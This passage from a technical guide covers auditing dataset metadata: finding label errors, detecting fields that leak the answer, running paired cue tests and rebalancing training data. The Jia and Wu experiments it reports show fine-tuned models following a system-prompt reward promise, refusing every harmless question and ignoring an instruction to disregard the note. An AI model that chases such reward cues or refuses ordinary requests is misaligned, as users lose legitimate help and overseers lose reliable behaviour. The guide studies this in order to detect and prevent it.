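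False alarms are typically rare but correct examples. A correctly tagged page in a small dialect resembles few others, so a classifier learns its tag late and predicts it unreliably, as it would a wrong tag. Deleting everything with a high score would delete such pages too.

### Similarity between picture and caption

Developers can check captions with CLIP's similarity score, which image collections also use as a filter. A low score can reveal a caption that belongs to another picture or is only a file name. The score is less likely to catch a caption with the right subject but a wrong detail, such as the wrong year. It also flags some true captions because they say things the picture can't show, like the name and location of the Taj Mahal Hotel in the Conceptual Captions example. If CLIP has learned a stereotype, a caption that repeats it may score well.

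It is hard to say how accurate these checks are. Pickler and colleagues mention detectors that look for mismatches between image and text, but leave them out of the benchmark because they rely on models trained on outside data. Outside training is also an advantage, since those models won't necessarily have learned the data set's own mistakes.

A similar method worked poorly on translated text, though. WikiMatrix, one of the collections that Kreutzer and colleagues audited, was also built by using a neural network to turn sentences into lists of numbers, then pairing sentences in different languages whose lists were close. Averaged across 20 languages, 68% of the audited pairs were not correct translations. Many had the same form but different facts. One paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of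 the Netherlands. The accuracy of captions could be quite different, but scoring them this way probably has a similar weakness, because a high score shows that two things are about similar subjects, not that one correctly describes the other.

### Language models as judges

A language model can check fields that require reading, such as the topic of a page. Nahum and colleagues had four models label each item using four different prompts, without showing them the existing label. They averaged the models' probabilities for each label and took the most probable label as the models' answer. When it differed from the existing label, two researchers reread the item.

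The judges disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the data set. Comparing these shares with the error rates shows that between 28% and 62% of the disputed labels were wrong. In three of the four data sets, most of the disputed labels were correct. When the judges gave their answer a probability above 95%, more than two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong. Nobody reread the items on which judges and labels agreed, so the recall, meaning the share of all wrong labels that the judges caught, is unknown.

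The same limitation affects one of its more striking results. After the corrections, all seven language models in a comparison scored higher, while two smaller models fine-tuned on the original labels scored lower. One of them, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. These changes are consistent with the smaller models having learned the data sets' mistakes. But the researchers changed a label only when the language models used as judges had disputed it, so every correction moved the labels towards the judges' answers. Some of those judges were also in the comparison.

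The judges in that study were older models, such as GPT-4 and PaLM2. More recent work suggests that judges are good enough to show human reviewers where to look, but not to replace them. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items in two data sets that translate English sentences into formal logic. When a language model selected the most likely errors, a human annotator could reach 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of one data set and 5% of the other. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to assign metadata to prompts found in software, then checked 100 items by hand. The model was 93.0% accurate on the prompt's language and 90.6% on its subject area. Mistakes were most common when the information was only implied or the categories differed in fine details.

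An accuracy of 93% on a sample of 100 has a confidence interval of about 86% to 97%, so a developer who needs 95% can't yet tell whether this judge is good enough. It is also safer to have a judge assign the field before it sees the existing value, as Nahum and colleagues did, because that value could influence its answer.

### Measuring a check on your own data

Published figures may not hold for a new collection, and a single figure can hide important differences. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared methods for finding label errors in pictures where each object should have a labelled box. Some methods could find the same total number of errors but differed in how high they ranked them, which matters to a developer who has time to review only the first thousand items on the list. Missing labels are a particular problem. In similar data, *From Label Error Detection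 to Correction* (2025) found that up to 66% of potentially recoverable missing boxes went undetected.

To measure a check's precision and recall, reviewers have to read some records it flagged and some it did not. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), a study of emotion labels, had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 180 flagged items and 60 unflagged ones. The model saw the text and its labels, but not which items had been flagged. Flagged items make up three-quarters of this sample by design, so its error rate is a poor estimate of the whole data set's unless reviewers weight the two groups by their true sizes.

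Suppose a check flags 1,000 of 10,000 records. Reviewers read 100 flagged records and find 60 wrong, then read 100 of the others and find 2 wrong. That suggests 600 errors among the flagged records and 180 among the remaining 9,000, for an overall error rate of 7.8%. Pooling the two samples would wrongly give 31%. The check's precision is 60%, and its recall is 600/780, or 77%.

The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on those 2 errors. The interval of 0.2 to 7.0% means that the unflagged records could contain between about 20 and 630 errors. Even if the figure of 600 were exact, the recall could be anywhere from 49% to 96%. To narrow that range, the reviewers should spend most of their remaining time on records that the check passed.

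## Finding fields that predict the answer and testing whether the model follows them

A field can pass every accuracy check and still be a harmful cue, like the reward notes in Jia and Wu's training data. Before training, developers can look for such fields by using the data alone to find which ones predict the target. After training, they can change those fields on test questions and see whether the model's answers change. This second test is necessary because a model may not use a field that predicts the target well.

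### Listing what the model sees

The list of fields should come from the finished text that the model receives, not from database columns, because software often adds labels or a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a user's request), or puts sources in a fixed order. The list should also include empty fields, because a missing value can be informative.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case in Who&When Pro. Developers use this collection of step-by-step records of AI agents to test whether a model can find the step where an agent went wrong. Its makers created the errors by adding an instruction at one step and letting the agent continue. In the records of an agent called ALFAgent, the steps after the error contained no written reasoning. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error in 310 of 311 records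 without using the content of the text, while GPT-4.1, which read the records, found it in 58.8%.

In an exploratory experiment, Jia and Wu tested whether models would follow a cue in the system prompt. They fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions, with a system prompt that promised "5 reward" for an appropriate response. At test time, the prompt promised the reward for declining to answer harmless questions, such as what colour the sky is. The models refused all 200 questions in each of three training runs, while control models trained without the promise refused none.

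### A predictor that sees only metadata

The next step is to train a small classifier to predict the target from the listed fields, with the content hidden. If it does better than always guessing the most common target, the fields carry information about the answer.

A table of counts is enough to check whether a single field predicts the answer. In the forum example, guessing from the "Verified" tag is right on (450 + 450) / 1,000 = 90% of answers, compared with 50% for always guessing the same verdict.

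Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the target a field removes, in bits:

I(M; Y) = Σ P(m, y) log₂ [P(m, y) / (P(m) P(y))].

The sum covers every combination of a field value m and a target y. Half the forum answers have the tag and half are acceptable, so each of the four combinations would make up 0.25 of the data if the two were unrelated. Instead, two combinations make up 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each:

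I = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits.

The verdict starts with one bit of uncertainty, so the tag removes a little over half of it.

Mutual information can reveal fields that accuracy misses. Suppose 90% of answers are acceptable overall, but the share is 99% on one half of the forum and 81% on the other. The best guess is "acceptable" on both halves, so knowing which half an answer comes from doesn't raise accuracy above 90%. But it provides about 0.08 bits of information, which a model can use to lower its loss.

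Both measures can miss a rare cue. If 10 of the 1,000 forum answers have a "Staff pick" badge and all 10 are acceptable, the badge raises accuracy only from 50% to 51% and provides about 0.01 bits. Jia and Wu's models learned from a cue that was about as rare. Pointwise mutual information is better suited to this problem because it measures one value of a field at a time:

PMI(m, y) = log₂ [P(m, y) / (P(m) P(y))].

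For the badge and "acceptable", this is log₂(0.01 / 0.005) = 1 bit, compared with 0.85 bits for the "Verified" tag. But a badge that appeared only once would also score 1 bit, so a developer should also check the count.

A classifier that uses several fields needs separate test data, because it could memorise nearly unique values, such as web addresses. Xu and Gao put all the records of each task in either the training set or the test set, so their classifiers couldn't succeed by remembering a task.

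### Models that saw half the input

Researchers used this kind of test on text well before they applied it to metadata. In natural-language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to predict the answer.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the test items in SNLI, a widely used collection, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied text, the classifier scored 52 to 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

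The cause was how people had written the hypotheses. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They often wrote false sentences quickly by using a word like "nobody", and wrote true ones by using a more general word, such as "animal" instead of "dog". Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, often because the worker had added a purpose for the action. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of a true sentence was about animals outdoors.

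Gururangan and colleagues found these words with pointwise mutual information. They first added 100 to every count, which kept words that appeared only a few times from topping the list. That is sensible when looking for widespread habits, but it would hide a cue as rare as the staff badge.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues applied the test to ten collections in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their hypothesis-only model was clearly more accurate than always choosing the most common label. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, when the best published result for models given both sentences was 80.6%. On three of the other four, it gave every item the most common label, and on the fourth it did no better than that.

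### Legitimate predictors and shortcuts

Answering correctly from only part of the input isn't always a flaw. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions.

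The models' written reasoning suggests how they did it. Sometimes they used a trivial pattern, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence, but the difference is large. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, similarly has models answer from the options and then guess the question.

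Changing a suspected shortcut tests more directly whether the model follows it. One science question offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. A model chose the car engine, which was correct, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which was also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

The main question about a metadata field is whether it will predict the answer for the same reason when the model is in use. The dish named in a recipe page's address is a legitimate clue to the page's topic, and new pages will have it too. But if moderators add the "Verified" tag only after reading an answer, a model meant to judge answers before moderation will never see the tag on a new answer, however accurate it was in the training data. A developer should therefore find out who sets a field,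 when they set it and what would make them change it. Repeating the calculation for each source and period also helps, because a field that predicts the target in only one of them may reflect how someone assembled the data. The patient numbers in the breast cancer competition would have failed this check.

A strong predictor can also mean that the labels themselves are flawed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined labels that are supposed to mark the step at which an agent's task became impossible. In τ-bench, an agent benchmark, replaying the task could verify such a step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the label followed a convention that usually put it where the agent gave up, so picking the last step every time almost always matched the label. Among failures with a verified step, position predicted the label hardly better than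 chance.

### Cues that appear only in combination

Testing fields one at a time can miss a perfect cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an example by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | Open | False |
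| C | False | True | Open |
| E | Open | False | True |

Each word appears equally often with all three labels, so a classifier that sees only one of the sentences can do no better than chance, but the two words together always determine the label.

The same thing can happen with metadata. Suppose moderators on a cooking board tag good answers, while those on a legal board tag answers that need correction. If the boards are the same size and half the answers on each are good, neither the board nor the tag predicts quality on its own, but together they do. A classifier that adds up a separate weight for each field would miss this, even if it had both fields. A decision tree could find it, because it can use the tag differently on each board. Testing every pair of fields is often practical, since 20 fields make only 190 pairs, but the same fields make 1,140 sets of three.

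A field can also help predict the answer when combined with the content. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6% by adding the last noun of the premise, which seemed useless to a human reader. With that noun, the model solved about 15% of the items that had counted as hard because the hypothesis alone wasn't enough. So if a metadata-only predictor fails, that rules out only the patterns it could have learned.

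### The paired test

A model may not use a field that predicts the answer, even if it scores about the same as a classifier that sees only that field. On AFTraj, another collection of agent failures, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that saw only the words of the current step. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, but both were right on only 36. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the errors that researchers had inserted, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but on only 20.0% of the errors that agents had made on their own, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1.

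To find out what a model uses, a tester has to change the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes earlier work that did this with inference models to check whether they ignored the premise. The paired test applies the same approach to metadata.

The tester takes questions the model hasn't trained on and picks a wrong option at random for each. The model then answers each question without the cue, with the cue on the correct option, and with the cue on the chosen wrong option. Jia and Wu also recommend a version with the cue on every option, which shows whether its mere presence disrupts the model. Only the cue changes between versions. The model should give its most probable answer each time, because sampled answers could differ by chance.

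A control model takes the same test. It should have the same starting point, questions and training settings, but no cue in its training data. Without a control, a tester can't tell how much of the effect came from training on the cue.

The main results are cue-free accuracy, accuracy under a misleading cue and the cue-following rate. They are best read together because each can mislead on its own. High cue-free accuracy can hide a strong dependence on the cue. Low accuracy under a misleading cue could mean that the model follows the cue or that the cue confuses it. The cue-following rate can reflect a preference for one answer option. In one of Jia and Wu's tests, a model seemed to follow the cue on 17.3% of questions, but it favoured option A on every question, and the cue was on A in 17.3% of them.

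### A test with 300 questions

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 questions with five options each, with these invented results:

| | Model trained with cue | Control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, no cue | 240 (80%) | 246 (82%) |
| Correct, cue on correct option | 294 (98%) | 258 (86%) |
| Correct, cue on wrong option | 120 (40%) | 222 (74%) |
| Chose the marked wrong option | 165 (55%) | 36 (12%) |

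Without the cue, the two models differ by only 2 percentage points. With a misleading cue, the first model's accuracy is 34 points lower than the control's, and it chose the marked option in most of its mistakes. Its other 15 wrong or unreadable answers are included in the total of 300, because leaving out unreadable answers could make a model look more or less dependent on the cue than it is.

As with Jia and Wu's controls, the control's 12% is above chance (about 4.5% here), so the cue has some influence even on a model that was never trained with it.

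A Wilson interval gives the uncertainty in these rates. For an observed rate r on n questions, the 95% limits are

[r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For r = 0.55 and n = 300, the Wilson interval is 49% to 61%. The control's interval is 9% to 16%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. The Wilson formula also works well near 0% and 100%, where the familiar "plus or minus" formula fails. If a model follows the cue on all 300 questions, the "plus or minus" formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval is 98.7% to 100%.

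Because each question appears in several versions, the tester can also count answers that changed from the correct option to the marked wrong one. Jia and Wu did this using the models' internal scores for the options. Qwen3 scored the marked wrong option highest on all 294 questions, but only 233 (79%) were changes from a correct answer. On the other 61, it hadn't scored the correct option highest even without the cue.

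A test like this can also show whether a simple instruction helps. In an earlier run with 300 questions, Qwen3 followed the misleading note on 296. When Jia and Wu told it to ignore the note, it still followed it on 291. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

### Why one training run is not enough

The interval of 49% to 61% applies to one trained model. If the developer retrained the model on the same data, with a different random order and different random starting values, the new model might depend on the cue more or less. Testing the first model on more questions would narrow the interval but would not measure this variation.

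Suppose three runs give cue-following rates of 55%, 31% and 70%. The mean is 52% and the standard deviation is about 20 points. Pooling the 900 answers would give an interval of 49% to 55%, which is far too narrow for predicting the next run's rate. The developer should report the number of questions and either all three rates or their mean and standard deviation.

Jia and Wu's tests of Llama with "Cost" notes showed a spread this wide, with a standard deviation of 19.1 points between runs. Drawing a new sample of 300 questions for each run would by itself produce a standard deviation of less than 3 points.

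### Depending on a cue without following it

A model can depend on a cue even if its answers don't match where the cue points. Xu and Gao found this when they fine-tuned two small Qwen models to locate errors in the ALFAgent records. The models scored 99.7 to 100%, about 41 points higher than GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then left each error in place but filled in the missing reasoning after it with new text about the task, so that the reasoning ran to the last step.

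The fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, but at most 8.4% of the answers that had matched the old ending of the reasoning changed to match the new one. Most of the wrong answers after the error matched neither ending. A tester who measured only how often the models followed the cue would have concluded that they barely used it.

The added text could have made the task harder for any model, so Xu and Gao measured that too. With the text added, one of the Qwen models lost 4.5 points before fine-tuning, and a classifier that couldn't see where the reasoning stopped lost 9. Neither drop accounts for the fine-tuned models' losses. Putting a generic sentence in each empty field instead separated the fine-tuned models from the others less clearly, so a weak result from one change doesn't rule out dependence.

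Some cues, such as a style of phrasing, can't be moved to another option. A tester can instead paraphrase the suspect passage, then paraphrase a different passage as a control. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the ALFAgent records barely changed under either paraphrase, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the wording of the error. However, the paraphrases weakened the cue without removing it. A classifier trained on the original wording still found 273 of 285 errors.

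### Clustering explanations to find unlisted cues

All these tests require someone to suspect a field first, but Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) looks for cues that nobody has listed. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the study that exposed the horse classifier. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for much larger datasets.

SpRAy first makes a heatmap for each picture in a category, showing which pixels contributed to the model's decision. It does this by distributing the model's score for the category backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. It then groups similar heatmaps together. If most heatmaps for "horse" highlight the animal but one group highlights a corner, a person can look at those pictures and find the copyright mark. Anders and colleagues added a score for how cleanly the heatmaps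 separate into groups, so that people don't have to check every category.

They tested the method on handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, they gave 20% of its pictures a distinctive colour and trained a network. The heatmaps of coloured and plain pictures separated clearly for six of the ten digits. For five of those six, colouring every test picture reduced the network's accuracy to below 30%, so the network had learned to use the colour. The method missed at least one case, because the network for the digit 8 often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its heatmaps didn't show this.

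On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues checked by hand the 20 categories with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a suspicious feature. In the other two groups, it was hardly better than chance, and some low-scoring categories had such features too. The method found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, and it found mannequins' heads in pictures of stoles.

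It also raised false alarms. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but shouldn't identify them. Someone who checked only the top group would have missed the third. No score can determine whether a feature is legitimate.

Looking for unusual examples is easier than looking for unusual heatmaps, but it can fail on this kind of cue. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, then tried to find the patched pictures by looking for outliers in the network's internal activity. This barely beat guessing (AUC just above 0.5). When they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those "airplane", the AUC was 1.0. A correctly labelled picture with an extra cue still resembles others in its category, so it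 doesn't stand out.

More recent work tries to make the explanations easier to read. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, first describe an input as a sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary, such as edges at particular angles. In the simplest version of their method, the contribution of pattern j is

Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ),

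where f(x) is the model's output, dⱼ is the pattern and αⱼ is how much of it the input contains. The result is a list of patterns instead of a map of pixels, and because the dictionary doesn't depend on the model, a developer can compare two models directly.

The approach works only as well as its dictionary, and a good dictionary can be hard to build. For handwritten digits, a dictionary of 800 patterns learned from the data reproduced the images with about half the error of a dictionary of around 10,000 patterns defined by formulas. Schnake and colleagues apply the method to images, heart recordings and mass spectrometry. Text would need a different dictionary, and if a developer leaves an odd formatting habit out of it, the habit won't be named in the explanation.

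### Tracing an answer to training examples

The other way to find unlisted cues is to start with a suspicious answer and look for the training examples behind it. This is called training-data attribution. In principle, an example's influence is how much the answer would change if the developer removed the example and trained again. In practice, that would take a separate training run for each example, so most methods estimate it. One estimate asks how a single training step on example z would change the loss on the test question:

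change in test loss ≈ −η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z),

where η is the size of the step and each ∇L is a gradient, the list of adjustments that would most quickly increase the loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes the model better at producing the answer in question.

A method that takes less compute finds training examples that the model represents similarly. Feng and colleagues used it to explain why one extra word had helped their model. The hypothesis "The young boy is crying" contradicted a premise about a boy smiling at a camera. When the model was given only the hypothesis, the closest training examples were about crying boys and were labeled "true". When it was also given the word "camera", the closest examples were about smiling children and cameras and were labeled "false", so the model had apparently learned that children in front of cameras don't cry.

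This illustrates the cue convincingly, but it doesn't measure how often the method is right. Similar examples aren't necessarily influential. A search can return pictures or sentences that resemble the test item simply because they share its subject, and a person looking for a shortcut may see one that isn't there.

Even an exact measure of influence, found by removing an example and retraining, can be misleading when many examples support the same cue. Suppose a model predicts whether a forum answer is acceptable only from whether it is tagged, and 450 of the 500 tagged answers in its training data are acceptable. The model gives a tagged answer a 0.9 probability of being acceptable. Removing one acceptable tagged answer and retraining lowers this to 449/499, a change of about 0.0002. Removing one unacceptable tagged answer instead raises it to 450/499, a change of about 0.0018, nine times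 as large. The most influential single examples are therefore the ones that contradict the shortcut, while each of the 450 examples that produced it looks unimportant.

Storage is another obstacle. A full gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters contains 8 billion numbers, so storing one for each of 8,000 fine-tuning examples would mean storing 64 trillion numbers. Keeping gradients only for the parameters added by LoRA takes much less space, but a pretraining collection has far more than 8,000 documents.

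Both problems are smaller when the developer examines groups of examples instead of single ones. Removing all 450 acceptable tagged answers would reduce the probability from 0.9 to 0, and testing that takes one extra training run instead of 1,000. But the developer has to decide how to group the examples, so the results still depend on thinking of the right field.

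## Removing, correcting and rebalancing metadata

A developer who has found a faulty field can delete it, correct it, drop the affected examples, weaken the field's correlation with the target, or add examples in which the field would predict the wrong target. The choice depends on how training uses the field, because a repair that helps one use can harm another.

The forum's "Verified" tag is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 answers. If a developer trains only on tagged answers, correcting the tags replaces 50 bad answers with 50 good ones. But if the model sees the tag while it judges the answer, the same corrections raise the tag's reliability from 0.9 to 1, and the only 100 examples that contradicted the shortcut of relying on the tag now support it. Correction therefore suits fields used as targets, filters or sampling weights, while a cue the model can see usually needs a different fix.

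### Rewriting captions

Captions are well suited to correction, but nobody can rewrite hundreds of millions of them by hand. In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) used captioning models to write new ones. They started from almost unfiltered web data. Common filters discard 60 to 90% of such data, including many good pictures with useless captions, such as "Image Not Found". The researchers then trained CLIP models of the same design, with the same computing budget, on different mixtures of web captions and captions written by the BLIP2 model.

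The best mixture kept the web captions whose similarity to their pictures passed a threshold, gave the remaining pictures new captions, and dropped any new pair that fell below the same threshold. With 128 million pairs to choose from, this beat the best filter for web captions by 2% on ImageNet and by 4% on average across 38 tasks. It was also about twice as good at retrieval (finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption). With 1.28 billion pairs, the ImageNet gain shrank but the retrieval gain remained large.

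Machine-written captions describe more of what is visible, but they resemble one another more than web captions do. Nguyen and colleagues compared two versions of BLIP2 and found that fine-tuning it on MS-COCO, a standard captioning collection, reduced the number of distinct three-word sequences in a million captions from 2.72 million to 1.97 million. A CLIP model trained on the more uniform captions scored 22.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.1% for one trained on the other captions, although its retrieval score was higher (54.9% against 50.7%). The fine-tuned BLIP2 had done much better on a captioning benchmark (119.7 against 80.6), so that benchmark is a poor guide for choosing a captioner.

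A captioner given only the picture also loses names, places and dates. Like Nucleus-Image, *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) addresses this by giving the captioner web text too, in this case the alt-text and page title for each of a billion images. The new captions averaged 57 words, about eight times the length of the alt-text, and the captioner could sometimes correct the alt-text by reading words in the picture. *CLIPS* (2024) instead uses the web caption during training. Its image model trains on a random part of each long synthetic caption, while a second component learns to produce the full synthetic caption from the picture and the web caption.

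If the captioner is shown the alt-text, false or prejudiced alt-text can shape the new caption. The captioner may also be biased by its own training data. BLIP2, for example, was trained partly on LAION-400M, the dataset in which crime words appeared disproportionately with men and with people perceived as Middle Eastern. Classification and retrieval scores don't measure whether captions are true or fair, so a developer who rewrites captions to remove stereotypes should repeat the word counts on the new captions.

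### Deleting the field or the examples

If a developer deletes the forum tag before training, no examples are lost and the model can't learn to use the tag directly. But it may still be able to infer the tag from the text. Suppose the moderators' friends sign their posts, so that the presence of a signature matches the tag on 95% of answers, whatever their quality. The signature then agrees with the correct verdict on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of answers. The breast scans and chest X-rays also contained traces of their origin. Developers can estimate how much information about a deleted field remains by training a small classifier to predict it from the rest of the content.

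Jia and Wu propose removing unintended fields but didn't test whether this fixes the problem. The closest evidence comes from their control models, which were trained without notes and followed misplaced notes far less often. This evidence supports only deletion before training, because removing notes from prompts afterwards leaves the model's dependence on them in place.

Dropping the examples that contain a suspicious feature is just as simple, but more wasteful. Anders and colleagues point out that it removes content the model could have learned from, which hurts most when data are scarce, and that retraining a large model may be too expensive. On the forum, dropping every tagged answer would leave 500 answers, only 50 of them acceptable. To break the link between tag and verdict by dropping examples, the developer would have to cut each combination of the two to 50 answers, keeping 200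 of the 1,000.

### Reweighting the 1,000 answers

Reweighting breaks the same link while keeping every answer. The developer multiplies each example's loss by

w = P(m) P(y) / P(m, y),

where m is the value of the field and y is the target. The numerator is how common the combination would be if field and target were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

As in the calculation of mutual information, the numerator is 0.25 for every combination of tag and verdict. The 900 matching answers (tagged and acceptable, or untagged and unacceptable) each get a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, and the 100 others each get 0.25 / 0.05, or 5. The 450 tagged acceptable answers then have a total weight of 250, as do the 50 tagged unacceptable ones. The two untagged groups also have total weights of 250 each, so the tag no longer predicts the verdict.

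The cost is that a few answers now count for a lot. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25) ≈ 360.

An average over the weighted answers is about as uncertain as one over 360 equally weighted answers. For a balanced two-way choice like this one, the effective size is 4p(1 − p) times the number of examples. At p = 0.99, the 1,000 answers would have an effective size of only about 40, and at p = 1 reweighting is impossible because there are no contradicting examples to weight.

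Deleting the tag keeps the full value of all 1,000 answers, so it is the better choice if the text contains no trace of the tag. If there are traces, reweighting has an advantage. The signatures in this example depend only on the tag, so once reweighting makes the tag unrelated to the verdict, the signatures don't predict the verdict either.

Reweighting also magnifies mistakes. Each of the 100 contradicting answers counts nine times as much as a matching one, so a wrong verdict on one of them also counts nine times as much. A developer should therefore have someone reread those 100 answers before raising their weight.

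### Training for the worst group

A large network can also get around the weights by memorising the 100 exceptions. Once it gives nearly every training target a probability close to 1, the losses are almost zero and there is little left to weight. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, ran into this problem with a related method called Group DRO. It divides the examples into groups by cue and target, like the four combinations of tag and verdict, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

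minimise over the model's parameters: max over groups g of (average loss on g).

The weights therefore change during training as different groups fall behind. Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The other two tasks use datasets described earlier, CelebA (celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare) and MultiNLI (in which words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction). The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

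| | Ordinary training | Group DRO, long training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

After long training, Group DRO fitted nearly every training example, and on two of the tasks it was hardly better than ordinary training. Stopping early prevented the network from memorising the rare groups, so it had to learn patterns that also worked on new examples from those groups. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks but not on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training when both stopped early. Stopping early was not enough without Group DRO, and accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds was only 6.7%.

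### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Last-layer retraining needs them for only a small set and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network can learn the right feature and still not use it. They trained a network on birds whose backgrounds always matched their type. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

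Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network and throws away its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each answer. They then train a new last layer on a small set in which every group is the same size. This takes minutes on one graphics processor. They compared worst-group accuracy with published results for other methods:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
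|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Equal-sized groups, rest dropped | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

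In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are a cue for toxicity. Just Train Twice gives more weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. Retraining the last layer worked about as well as Group DRO, but it too lowered average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

The method did less well on medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did, so the team pasted patches onto some photographs of malignant lesions to create the missing group. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but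 lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, which in a clinic would mean many more false alarms.

The heatmaps still highlighted the patch in some pictures. Le and colleagues found that some of the network's internal features responded to both lesions and patches, and a new last layer can only use or drop such a feature. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes more generally that high accuracy on the worst group doesn't prove that the rest of the network ignores the cue, so the paired test is still necessary after a repair.

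Retraining the last layer can improve worst-group accuracy even when the retraining data seem as unbalanced as the original training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) later examined why. The researchers first suspected that the gain came from how networks represent data they have already seen, but their experiments didn't support that. They then varied the balance of both data sets separately, from rare groups 5% as large as the common ones up to equal sizes. The new layer gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. The benefit therefore comes mainly from balancing, as in the forum calculation, and retraining only the last layer takes little compute.

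### When nobody has labelled the groups

These methods need to know which examples contradict the cue. That is easy for the forum tag, which is a field in the data, but hard for an unlisted cue such as a signature. Some methods therefore use a first model's mistakes as a guide. One that Hill and colleagues examined, automatic feature reweighting, retrains the last layer with a weight for each example proportional to

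exp(−γ p̂),

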